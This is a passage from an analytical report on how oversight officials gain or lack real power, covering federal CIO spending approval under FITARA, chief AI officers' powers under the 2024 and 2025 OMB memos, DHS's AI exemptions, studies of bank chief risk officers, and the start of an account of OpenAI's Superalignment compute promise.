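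The reports list approved contracts, so they would omit purchases that escaped approval, such as the claims software the bureau bought as "data analysis." OMB could find such purchases by comparing the reports with federal spending data, as GAO did in 2018, but the memo does not require it to. CIOs also don't have to report what they refused or changed, so the reports can't show whether approval makes any difference.

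The memo may help CIOs more through its rules on information. Agencies must ask vendors for data on what the agency pays for IT products and how much its staff use them, and must require this data in new contracts. A CIO who can see that a bureau uses only a third of its licenses, or pays twice what another bureau pays, has a much better case for rejecting a purchase.

Officials welcomed the political support. In the government's announcement, *Cutting the Waste*, Transportation CIO Pavan Pidugu said the policy provided the backing "to have a voice - not just a seat - at the table." Former officials who spoke to GovCIO Media & Research were more cautious. Hemant Baidwan, a former acting CIO at Homeland Security, said the policy would fail if approvals became a bottleneck. Barlet, who supported the idea, warned that staff who find the process too slow may turn to unauthorized software. Leslie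 Beavers, a former deputy CIO at the Pentagon, pointed out that department-level officials are far from the tools' users and may misjudge what those users need.

The plan also lost its main sponsor, federal CIO Greg Barbaccia, early. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*, reported his planned departure in early July, when CIOs still had four monthly reports to file. Barbaccia also served as a chief AI officer, as many agency CIOs do.

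### Did the authority fail, or did CIOs never receive it?

Skeptics of budget authority can treat FITARA as a failure. Congress gave CIOs the power to approve IT spending and backed it with years of hearings, but a decade later many federal IT projects were still late and expensive. On this reading, approval rights do little for an official who lacks the expertise or the allies to use them.

The other reading is that most CIOs never received the power that the law describes. They could not refuse purchases they did not know about, and in 2016 agencies' own lists missed billions of dollars' worth. Most agencies had no process that fully met even OMB's relaxed rule. On this reading, the contract audit shows little about the effect of that power, just as a drug trial shows little about a drug that most patients never took.

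The second reading fits the evidence on CIOs better, at least up to 2018. Its weakness is that anyone who believes in budget authority can explain away every disappointing result by saying the overseer didn't really have it. A fair test would examine how projects turn out at agencies where the CIO sees nearly every purchase and sometimes refuses one. The VA's CIO comes closest to holding the money, but GAO's data give no sign that this CIO saw more purchases than others did.

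The first reading fits OMB better. OMB had power over long-troubled projects and could see which ones they were, since agencies report their risk ratings to it. The law required OMB to refuse these projects money, but OMB concluded that it never had to. An official with a clear right to stop spending may still avoid using it, especially if that means fighting a cabinet department.

FITARA is also evidence that a legal duty is not enough to give an overseer power. Agencies ignored much of the law for years and usually faced only a critical report or a poor grade. Similarly, the Pentagon's research office had a broad legal duty to supervise research budgets, but its staff could barely see them.

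A company that gives its AI overseer spending approval could check within a few months whether she really has it. Someone outside her office would draw 100 recent AI purchases at random from payment records, rather than from her own list, count how many she had seen before anyone signed, and ask what she had refused or changed. If she had seen only 11, the company would need to fix how purchases reach her before it could tell whether her approval matters.

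## What powers government chief AI officers have

FITARA gave agency CIOs a legal right to approve IT spending, though many of them rarely got to use it. Chief AI officers (CAIOs) can only advise on spending, but they do decide some questions about which risk rules apply to an AI system.

### How the job began and how it changed

President Biden ordered agencies to appoint CAIOs in October 2023. The following March, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10, defined the job. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to take certain precautions with AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The CAIO ran the agency's program for managing these risks and helped set up controls to keep non-compliant AI out of use. One suggested control was the authorization to operate, a sign-off that federal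 systems need before they run. CAIOs were to help the officials who grant this authorization weigh AI risks. This gave CAIOs a role in a decision that could stop a launch, but no veto.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In April, Vought's memo, M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. It kept many of the precautions, now for "high-impact" uses, but changed who decides what:

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
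|---|---|---|
| Exempting a use that the memo presumes to be risky | Only the CAIO could do this | Another official can do it and notify the CAIO, who can reverse it |
| Waiving a required practice | Only the CAIO | Only the CAIO |
| Running a pilot without all the practices | No general exemption | The CAIO can allow it if the pilot is small and short |
| Stopping a use that breaks the rules | The agency must stop it; the CAIO helps set up controls | The agency must stop it; the CAIO oversees compliance |
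| Granting more time | OMB could give up to a year | No provision |
| AI spending | The CAIO advises | The CAIO advises |
| Minimum rank at smaller agencies | Grade 15 on the federal pay scale | Grade 14 |

The change to exemptions matters most. Both memos list AI uses that are presumed risky. Under the first memo, a bureau that wanted to exempt one of these uses from the rules had to convince the CAIO. Under the 2025 memo, the bureau's own official can make the decision, and the CAIO has to notice and reverse any mistake. The 2025 memo also separates the decision about AI risk from the authorization to operate.

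CAIOs have two powers that can restrain an agency. They can declare at any time that a use of an AI system is high-impact after all, and they can revoke a waiver. If the system then lacks a required practice, the agency must stop using it. The memo doesn't specify which official has to switch it off.

Neither memo gives the CAIO a budget of their own. The first told agency heads to consider what resources the work needed and to request more if necessary. The second tells agencies to "allocate appropriate resources", but also to rely on existing tools and processes where possible to avoid adding bureaucracy. The second memo could therefore support either a CAIO's request for testers or a finance chief's refusal.

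### How a system gets approved

Suppose a bureau has bought its $6 million software for sorting benefit claims and wants to use it. Under the 2025 memo, an official first decides whether the use is high-impact. The memo presumes so when the software's output is a principal basis for deciding who gets benefits. The official might write that the software only sorts claims and that clerks make the decisions. If the CAIO accepts this, the bureau can skip the practices required for high-impact uses. But the memo also says a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, so the CAIO would have grounds to object.

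If the use is high-impact, the bureau must test the software before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and let users and the public give feedback. The 2025 list omits two requirements from the 2024 memo, under which agencies also had to notify people harmed by an AI decision that affected their rights and to offer ways to opt out of such decisions.

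The impact assessment covers the software's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the software reviews it, then an official signs to accept the risk. Vought encourages agencies to have the risk accepted at "the lowest appropriate level", by someone accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. For the claims software, that could be the manager whose backlog the software would clear. The manager must receive the reviewer's comments but can sign even if the reviewer objects.

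The CAIO sets up this review process, but the memo does not require the CAIO's signature. A CAIO can object if the bureau skips one of the seven practices. If the bureau completes them all and the CAIO still thinks the software will wrongly reject too many claims, the CAIO can advise the agency head to stop it. The memo requires agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly reduce, but the CAIO need not be the one who decides when that is the case.

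### Who holds the job

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues searched for chief AI officers at 266 federal agencies in 2024 for their Stanford white paper, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025). They found 80 who were publicly named, including one at each of the 24 largest agencies. Seventy-one of them also held another post. Of the 80, 29% were also chief information officers and 15% were also chief data officers. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs.

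Some CAIOs told Wang and colleagues that combining the role with another job made sense because they already knew the agency's systems and had little time or money to create a new office. Smaller agencies may not have enough work for a full-time CAIO. But CAIOs at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time post, since answering questions from Congress and the press already took up much of their time. One interviewee thought that even the council of CAIOs knew too little about AI.

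A CAIO who is also the CIO can have more power than the AI memos give, because FITARA grants CIOs the right to approve IT contracts. They could refuse to approve a contract for an AI system whose tests look weak. But FITARA's record suggests that many such purchases would never reach the CIO. The same official may also run the agency's computer systems, and so have to judge the risks of a project from their own office.

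Of the 42 compliance plans that agencies published in 2024, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, but only 14 explained how it would achieve its aims. Twenty-five agencies had written guidance on generative AI, and nine described how their safeguards for it worked in practice. Only five mentioned setting up a dedicated AI team, while seven planned to expand an existing one.

### Shortages of money and staff

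About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request money for AI in their fiscal 2025 budget proposals. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support the CAIO's office, roughly enough for one or two experienced staff. The Defense Department asked for far more, $435 million for its chief digital and AI office, but that figure covers AI initiatives as well as the office's operations, so it is a poor measure of spending on oversight. Agencies sent most of these proposals to Congress in March 2024, the month OMB issued its first memo, so they had little time to work out what the new duties would cost.

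In compliance plans written six months later, agencies still described shortages. Twenty-eight of the 42 agencies identified barriers to responsible use of AI, and the Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Agencies reported similar problems in later plans. FedScoop reported that the small federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. cited pressure on funding and staffing, though not only for AI.

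For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO asked officials at 12 agencies about their difficulties using and managing generative AI. Eight agencies had trouble getting technical resources such as computing infrastructure, seven had trouble with funding, and six struggled to attract or develop people with the right expertise. Some may have wanted money to build systems rather than to check them, but the shortages would affect checking too. At the 11 agencies with public inventories, the number of listed AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, so there was also more to check.

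An agency can also spend money on governance without getting much done. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reported that in early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a CAIO, several working groups and an AI task force, but that inadequate governance structures and limited resources had kept it from carrying out its AI strategy effectively.

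### What happened when the deadlines arrived

The first deadline was in December 2024. FedScoop counted 227 uses that affected rights or safety in the government's consolidated list. According to *AI in Action*, a summary on the federal CIO website, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of such uses by mid-December and independent evaluations for more than 70%. OMB gave some agencies one-year extensions, but the 2025 memo replaced the rules before those ended and set a new deadline of April 3, 2026.

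For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use of AI that did not comply, and NASA said it had removed its noncompliant uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance information for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage of development.

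Other agencies instead reclassified AI tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may have been correct, since a general office assistant need not be the basis for any important decision about a person, but they also freed the agencies from completing the required practices.

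Some agencies kept high-impact AI uses even though work on them was unfinished. NASA's only high-impact use lacked an independent review, although the agency said it had proper guardrails. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop.

Waivers were rare. Most agencies did not mention them, and FedScoop described the Energy Department as one of the few using one. Its CAIO had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. Some agencies had promised to grant waivers sparingly. The National Archives, for example, lets its CAIO grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

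The small number of waivers does not show that CAIOs were strict, because relabeling a use was easier than getting a waiver. A CAIO who grants a waiver must justify it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Relabeling takes only a written decision by another official and a notice to the CAIO. The retirements are also hard to interpret. A CAIO may have insisted on them, or a bureau may have dropped a tool that nobody liked and that would have cost money to test.

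### Homeland Security's exemptions

DHS is the most important test of these rules because it uses AI in policing and immigration, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact in January. The department had exempted another 46 that the memo presumed to be high-impact, usually arguing that the AI only supported a decision.

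One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to check people's identities from their faces and fingerprints. ICE had used it since May 2025 but had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. The rules allowed this until April 2026.

DHS did not post its updated inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards and retired two high-impact ICE tools. One scored how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending, and the other screened résumés. The inventory does not show whether the risk rules caused either retirement.

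Some of the other changes reduced what DHS had to do. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explaining why, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved a license plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. A pilot can skip the required practices only if it is limited in size and length and the CAIO certifies it, so a determined CAIO could have insisted on the full set. DHS made one change in the other direction, raising an airport screening tool to high-impact.

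In September 2026 DHS gave its CAIO much broader power to make exceptions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the CAIO can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people. ICE said it would assess whether any AI used under the contract is consistent with the directive.

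Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the CAIO can lift a ban indefinitely, without telling lawmakers or the public and without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. Any decision to lift a ban must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the CAIO cannot override the 2025 memo's requirements. But the CAIO can now lift a department's own bans that go further than the memo. The directive also narrowed the job of the chief privacy officer, who used to ensure that AI did not erode privacy protections and now only has to ensure that it complies with them.

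Exemptions can also come from outside an agency. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Under the 2025 memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for screening applicants. A CAIO can still apply the full rules to a hiring tool, but a bureau that disagrees can now cite the personnel office's opinion.

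### One official for promotion and oversight

Both memos make the CAIO responsible for encouraging the use of AI and for policing it. Under the 2024 memo, the CAIO's duties included advocating for the benefits of AI, inside the agency and in public, and overseeing compliance with risk rules. Under the 2025 memo, the CAIO is expected to "champion their agency's AI goals".

There are good reasons to combine the two jobs. A CAIO who helps bureaus find useful software will hear about their projects early. Refusing or delaying AI can also do harm. If a tool helps doctors spot cancers they would otherwise miss, patients could die while it goes through another round of tests. A CAIO responsible for both benefits and risks has more reason to consider that harm than one accountable only for accidents.

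An agency can report that it doubled its number of AI uses more easily than it can count the wrongful refusals of benefits that a cautious CAIO prevented. Banks have had a related problem with chief risk officers who promoted risky products. The conflict between promoting AI and managing its risks is sharpest when a CAIO considers waiving a safeguard, because the CAIO is also responsible for removing obstacles to AI, and one permitted reason for a waiver is that the safeguard would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

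An agency could reduce the conflict by requiring an official with no duty to promote AI, such as the head of its privacy or civil rights office, to co-sign waivers and exemptions. The 2025 memo requires coordination with other officials on waivers, but not their consent. The second official would also need staff who could examine the system.

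## Did chief risk officers make banks safer?

Government chief AI officers are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Chief risk officers (CROs) have worked in large banks since the 1990s, and researchers can use share prices and published accounts to compare banks that had powerful CROs, weak ones or none.

Three studies of US banks reached results that appear to conflict but may be compatible, because the studies measured different things about the overseers and defined risk differently. One found smaller losses at banks with stronger risk management. Another found no measurable benefit from a legal requirement to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). The third found that banks with CROs used more of the riskiest derivatives.

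### Stronger risk management and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest US bank holding companies, which are the parent companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli went through each company's filings from 1994 to 2009 and recorded six features of its risk management:

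- whether it had a CRO or an equivalent official responsible for risk across the company
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was one of the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, not counting stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board committee in charge of risk included an independent director with experience in banking or finance
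- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six features into one index using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to features that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to guess whether pay matters more than meetings, but the weights don't show how well each feature reduces risk. The pay data also had gaps, because companies only have to disclose what their five highest earners make. The CRO was one of those five in only about a fifth of cases. In the other cases where a company had a CRO, they set the CRO's pay just below that of the fifth-highest earner. They argue that this overstates the importance of minor CROs and so makes a link with risk harder to find.

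The study's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in each year, or about 12 days. Across the whole sample, this loss averaged 4.7%.

Ellul and Yerramilli then tested whether a company's score in one year predicted its tail risk in the next, allowing for its size, profits, capital, bad loans and other characteristics. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had 5.4% lower tail risk. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the difference grew to 13.2%. For an average company, these estimates mean that its shares lose 4.4% or 4.1% on their worst days instead of 4.7%. The reduction is modest, and tail risk here measures falls in share prices rather than bank failures.

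Companies that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 also had 10.6% lower tail risk during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years. High-scoring companies also seemed to have held fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a fuller adjustment for company size. Some support for such a link comes from earlier research that Ellul and Yerramilli cite, in which lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay had lower default rates on the mortgages they made.

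Cautious banks may both hire powerful CROs and take fewer risks, which would explain the link between the two even if the CROs had no effect. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that never changes. But a board that became more cautious one year might still promote its CRO and cut the bank's risks that same year.

To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would change a company's score without otherwise affecting its risk. Scores had risen across the industry between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a US law that let banks enter new kinds of business. They used the rise at other companies of similar size to predict each company's own score from 2001 onward. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. The link also held in a separate test that allowed for each company's tail risk in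 the previous two years, in case past losses had changed both its risk management and its later risk-taking.

These tests make the alternative less likely but don't rule it out. Banks of similar size face similar rules and compete for similar customers, which could affect their later losses regardless of what their CROs do. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. They also found that the companies with the highest tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, and still had lower risk management scores over the following decade. This suggests lasting differences in culture, which make it harder to isolate the effect of the CRO.

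To learn which features mattered, Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two simpler measures, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with higher CRO pay. When they compared each company only with itself over the whole period, neither measure had a statistically significant link with tail risk. The full index did, so some combination of features may matter, but these results don't show that raising a CRO's pay would make a bank safer.

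### What happened when the law required a CRO

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act also required those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. A mandate like this helps researchers separate the effect of a CRO from the caution of banks that wanted one, because it forces the role on banks that had not chosen it.

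*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the act to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. It compared banks that had to create a committee or CRO role with banks that faced the same rule but had already complied. If the new overseers reduced risk, it should have fallen further at the banks that had to appoint them. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis, would cancel out.

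The study compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Its main measure of risk was volatility, or how much a bank's share price moves from day to day. Volatility fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

The test of CROs was much smaller because only four banks had to create the role, while 19 already had it. Average daily volatility fell by 1.5 percentage points at the 19 banks (from 3.2% to 1.7%) and by 1.2 points at the four (from 2.5% to 1.3%). After adjusting for other differences, Balasubramanyan and colleagues estimated that the new CROs had raised volatility by 0.4 percentage points, or 23% of its typical level.

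This apparent increase is weak evidence that CROs make banks riskier. The crisis had hit the 19 banks harder, so their volatility had further to fall. Volatility fell by almost half in both groups. The increase disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, which should be similar except for the legal requirement. Again they found no effect from risk committees. They could not do the same for CROs because only three banks near the $50 billion threshold met their criteria. The estimated chance of defaulting within a year did fall at some banks that had to create a committee, but this result changed with the definition of a committee and did not appear in the threshold comparison.

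Risk did fall after Congress passed the act, including at banks that already had the required overseers. Much of the drop came from the end of the crisis. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, the drop was far smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant in the group of banks used to study CROs. Other parts of the act may also have made banks safer, such as the requirement to test whether they could survive a severe recession.

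The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reached the same overall conclusion. One possible reason, according to a summary by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business (2023), is that the banks with most to gain from a CRO or risk committee already had one before 2010. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created the positions without giving them any power. They could not check this directly because they could not tell from public documents whether a CRO had the required expertise or really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. They instead counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a CRO.

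The same documents show that a bank can easily look more careful. The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. The increase was not significantly larger at banks that had to appoint new overseers than at the others.

### How appointing an overseer can add to risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why US banks bought so many complex derivatives before the financial crisis, just when many were appointing chief risk officers (CROs). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. The study covers the holdings of the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010.

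Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately rather than on an exchange, according to an account by the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and generally safer. If these banks had simply been expanding their whole derivatives business, they would probably have used more of both kinds.

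Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the risk experts' goals changed. They had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s by helping banks avoid disasters, but lost some of it in the booming 1990s. To show that they were still useful, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits. Their new aim was to maximize risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank earns relative to the risk it takes.

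Suppose a bank's rules allow it to risk losing $100 million on its trading, and its current trades put $60 million at risk. A CRO who wants to avoid disaster might be glad of the unused $40 million, but one who wants to maximize risk-adjusted returns may see it as a missed opportunity and recommend derivatives that use it up. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association release that CROs came to think the bank's margin for error "didn't serve shareholders". After regulators tightened their rules in the early 2000s, banks promoted many CROs to senior positions to show that they took risk seriously.

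The other explanation is that managers became less careful once someone else was in charge of risk. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something they consider good. Dobbin and colleagues apply the idea to organizations, arguing that appointing a CRO reassured the managers of a bank's trading desks that the bank had dealt with risk, so they did less to police their own traders.

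The same could happen at the insurer with the AI claims agent. Suppose its engineers find half of the serious flaws in their systems before launch. The insurer then appoints a head of AI risk with a tiny staff, who finds 20% of the flaws. The engineers check less carefully because they assume she will find what they miss, and they catch only 20% of the flaws she doesn't find. Together they find 36%, down from 50% before she arrived. She would need to find about 38% herself to bring the total back to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an overseer without enough staff can be worse than none.

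Banks may hire CROs because they plan to trade more complex products, which would also explain the link between CROs and derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with larger derivatives trading businesses tended to score higher on their index, which fits that explanation. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant rise in derivatives trading at the four banks that had to create a CRO role, but four banks are too few to settle the question.

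Holding more derivatives doesn't always make a bank riskier. A bank that makes fixed-rate loans, for example, can use swaps to protect itself against rising interest rates. The study by Pernell and colleagues measured which contracts banks held, so it provides better evidence about what CROs encouraged than about how much their banks lost.

Canada is a partial counterexample, because many of its banks also had CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian CROs had a different professional agenda or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better. Either way, the effect of appointing a CRO would depend on what the bank rewards the CRO for doing.

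### Do the three results fit together?

| | What the researchers measured about oversight | What they measured about risk | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli: 72 companies, 1995–2010 | Strength of the CRO and risk committee, on a six-part index | Share-price losses on the worst 5% of days | Tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower for each standard deviation on the index |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues: 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Whether the bank had a CRO or risk committee | Volatility, tail risk, chance of default and derivatives trading | No reliable effect from forced appointments |
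| Pernell and colleagues: 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had a CRO | Use of different kinds of derivatives | More use of the riskiest kinds at banks with a CRO |

These findings are easiest to reconcile if a strong CRO reduces risk but merely having a CRO does not. Ellul and Yerramilli counted chief credit officers with company-wide responsibilities as CROs, and by 2008 every company in their sample had someone who qualified. Differences between companies in that year therefore reflected the CRO's importance and the board's oversight. A bank that appointed a junior CRO just to satisfy the law would score poorly on their index, but the other two studies would count it the same as a bank with a powerful CRO.

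This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Having a CRO is one of the six parts of the index, and the share of companies with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, so some of the rise in scores came from new appointments rather than from stronger CROs. The CRO's relative pay, the most direct measure of the role's importance, had no significant link with tail risk when each company was compared with itself over time. A proper test would look only at banks that already had a CRO and follow what happened when some of those CROs gained or lost power.

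Another possibility is that forced appointments differ from voluntary ones. The four banks that had to create a CRO role had grown past $50 billion in assets without wanting one, and may have had little use for one. More recent research on risk committees at large US banks supports this. Banks that set up a committee before 2010, presumably by choice, had lower tail risk afterwards, although their share prices became more volatile overall. Those that set one up from 2010 onward, when the law required it, showed no reduction in risk. Banks whose voluntary committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad loans.

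A legal requirement may also take up some of the overseers' time. In 2017 interviews, chairs of risk committees at US financial companies estimated that about half of their meeting time went to regulatory matters. That left less time for risks that regulators had not thought of. The chairs didn't describe their committees as symbolic, and most dealt directly with the CRO.

The difference between the studies may also be smaller than it appears. Balasubramanyan and colleagues estimated that tail risk at banks with new risk committees rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, with a margin of error about twice that size. Their data are therefore compatible with a fall of up to 0.4 points. The lower of Ellul and Yerramilli's two estimates amounts to a fall of about 0.25 points, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues could have missed a benefit of that size.

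A CRO might lower a bank's tail risk and still increase its use of derivatives, by helping it avoid concentrated bets that could ruin it while encouraging it to trade more in products the CRO believes the bank understands. That bank's shares could fall less on bad days for years, until one of those products failed. Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that high-scoring companies did better in 2007 and 2008 counts against the idea that strong CROs made banks more fragile, but it doesn't rule out that the weaker CROs many banks appointed did.

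The evidence best supports the view that just appointing a CRO does not reliably make a bank safer. The evidence that strong CROs help is encouraging, but the banks that chose them may already have been more cautious, which could explain part of the effect. The causal evidence that appointing a CRO can increase risk is even weaker, but both ways this could happen are plausible enough that a company appointing an AI overseer should guard against them.

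### Reporting lines and missing risk officers

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 US banks and found that those whose CRO reported directly to the board did better in 2007 and 2008. They measured performance partly by the return on shares held through the crisis. Whether a bank had a risk committee made no difference.

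A direct reporting line to the board should help most when the chief executive is taking too much risk, because the CRO can warn the directors without the chief executive's permission. But a well-run bank might both set up such a line and make better loans, and these data cannot separate the effect of the line from the effect of good management. Mikes's comparison of Bank B and Goethebank is another reason for caution about reporting lines.

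*Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, looked instead at the board's own risk appetite practices, in which directors decide how much risk the bank should take. It reports that banks that adopted these practices after regulators intervened performed significantly better, and that the practices were strongly associated with tail risk. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that board oversight mattered more for tail risk during the crisis than the CRO's pay did.

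Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, is the best-known example of a bank without a CRO. Its CRO left in about April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and the bank took almost a year to hire a replacement, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*. The Federal Reserve found that the bank's executive pay rewarded short-term profits and a higher share price and included no incentives for managing risk, The Independent reported.

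The vacancy probably made it harder for the bank to respond, but some of the most damaging decisions came before it. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the bank put much of its new deposits into long-term securities while interest rates were low, which left it exposed when rates rose. The bank had a CRO for at least part of that time, so having one was not enough to prevent the risk. The review blames managers who pursued growth without the controls it required. A CRO who stayed but had no influence over those managers might have changed little.

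JPMorgan Chase had the opposite problem in 2012. A London-based trading team lost about $6 billion even though the bank had both a CRO and a board risk committee, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). One large loss does not prove that the overseers were useless, since nobody can count the losses they prevented. But the two cases suggest that having a CRO is not a reliable sign that a bank is safe.

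### Who controls the checkers' budget

None of these studies measured the risk department's budget or whether the CRO could refuse a trade or a new product. Ellul and Yerramilli's index includes the CRO's pay, but a bank could pay its CRO $2 million a year and give her only six analysts to watch thousands of traders. The research on CROs is mostly about the CRO's standing in the bank, or whether the bank has a CRO at all, so it cannot show what control over money or approvals would add.

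The closest test comes from internal auditors. In the three lines model they answer to the board, but in practice many also answer to management. Managers may want audits that save money or make operations run more smoothly. The audit committee, made up of board members, has more reason to want checks on internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and accounting errors. Auditors who spend time helping a factory cut its costs have less time to check who approved its payments.

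*Serving Two Masters* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2010) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 134 large US companies about how far the audit committee, rather than management, controlled the auditors' reporting line, the power to dismiss the head of internal audit, and the audit budget. Where the committee had more control, the auditors spent a larger share of their budget on checking internal controls.

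This result concerns who controls a budget, not how large it is. Two audit departments could each have $5 million, but one could spend $2 million on internal controls and the other $4 million because different people decide whether to renew their funding. Even without an order, the head of internal audit could work out which projects would please the person who approves next year's budget.

An AI overseer could face the same pressure. If the insurer's product chief paid for her tests, she might spend most of the money measuring how quickly the claims agent works and how often it makes expensive mistakes in customers' favor. Both are real problems that the product chief would want to know about. A board committee paying for the same number of tests might be more interested in how often the agent wrongly refuses claims. The Columbia investigators had the same worry about NASA's safety staff.

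In their survey, Abbott, Parker and Peters combined control of the budget with reporting lines and the power of dismissal, so the budget may have mattered less than the auditors' job security. Directors who worried about fraud might also have given the audit committee more control and asked for more checks on internal controls, without one causing the other. US companies were under pressure to check those controls after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The survey measured how auditors divided their work, not whether their companies suffered less fraud.

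## Disputes over computing power for safety teams at AI companies

Safety teams at AI companies usually depend on executives for their compute, and those executives also want to train and sell the models. The best-documented dispute was at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and publicly promised the work a fifth of its compute. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned, people familiar with its work were saying the team had never received most of that compute, and OpenAI had closed the team.

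### The promise and the quarterly budget

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* describes a plan that needed compute even more than staff. The team would build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years.

The promise impressed people who cared about safety. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leike later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Farrow and Marantz thought the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

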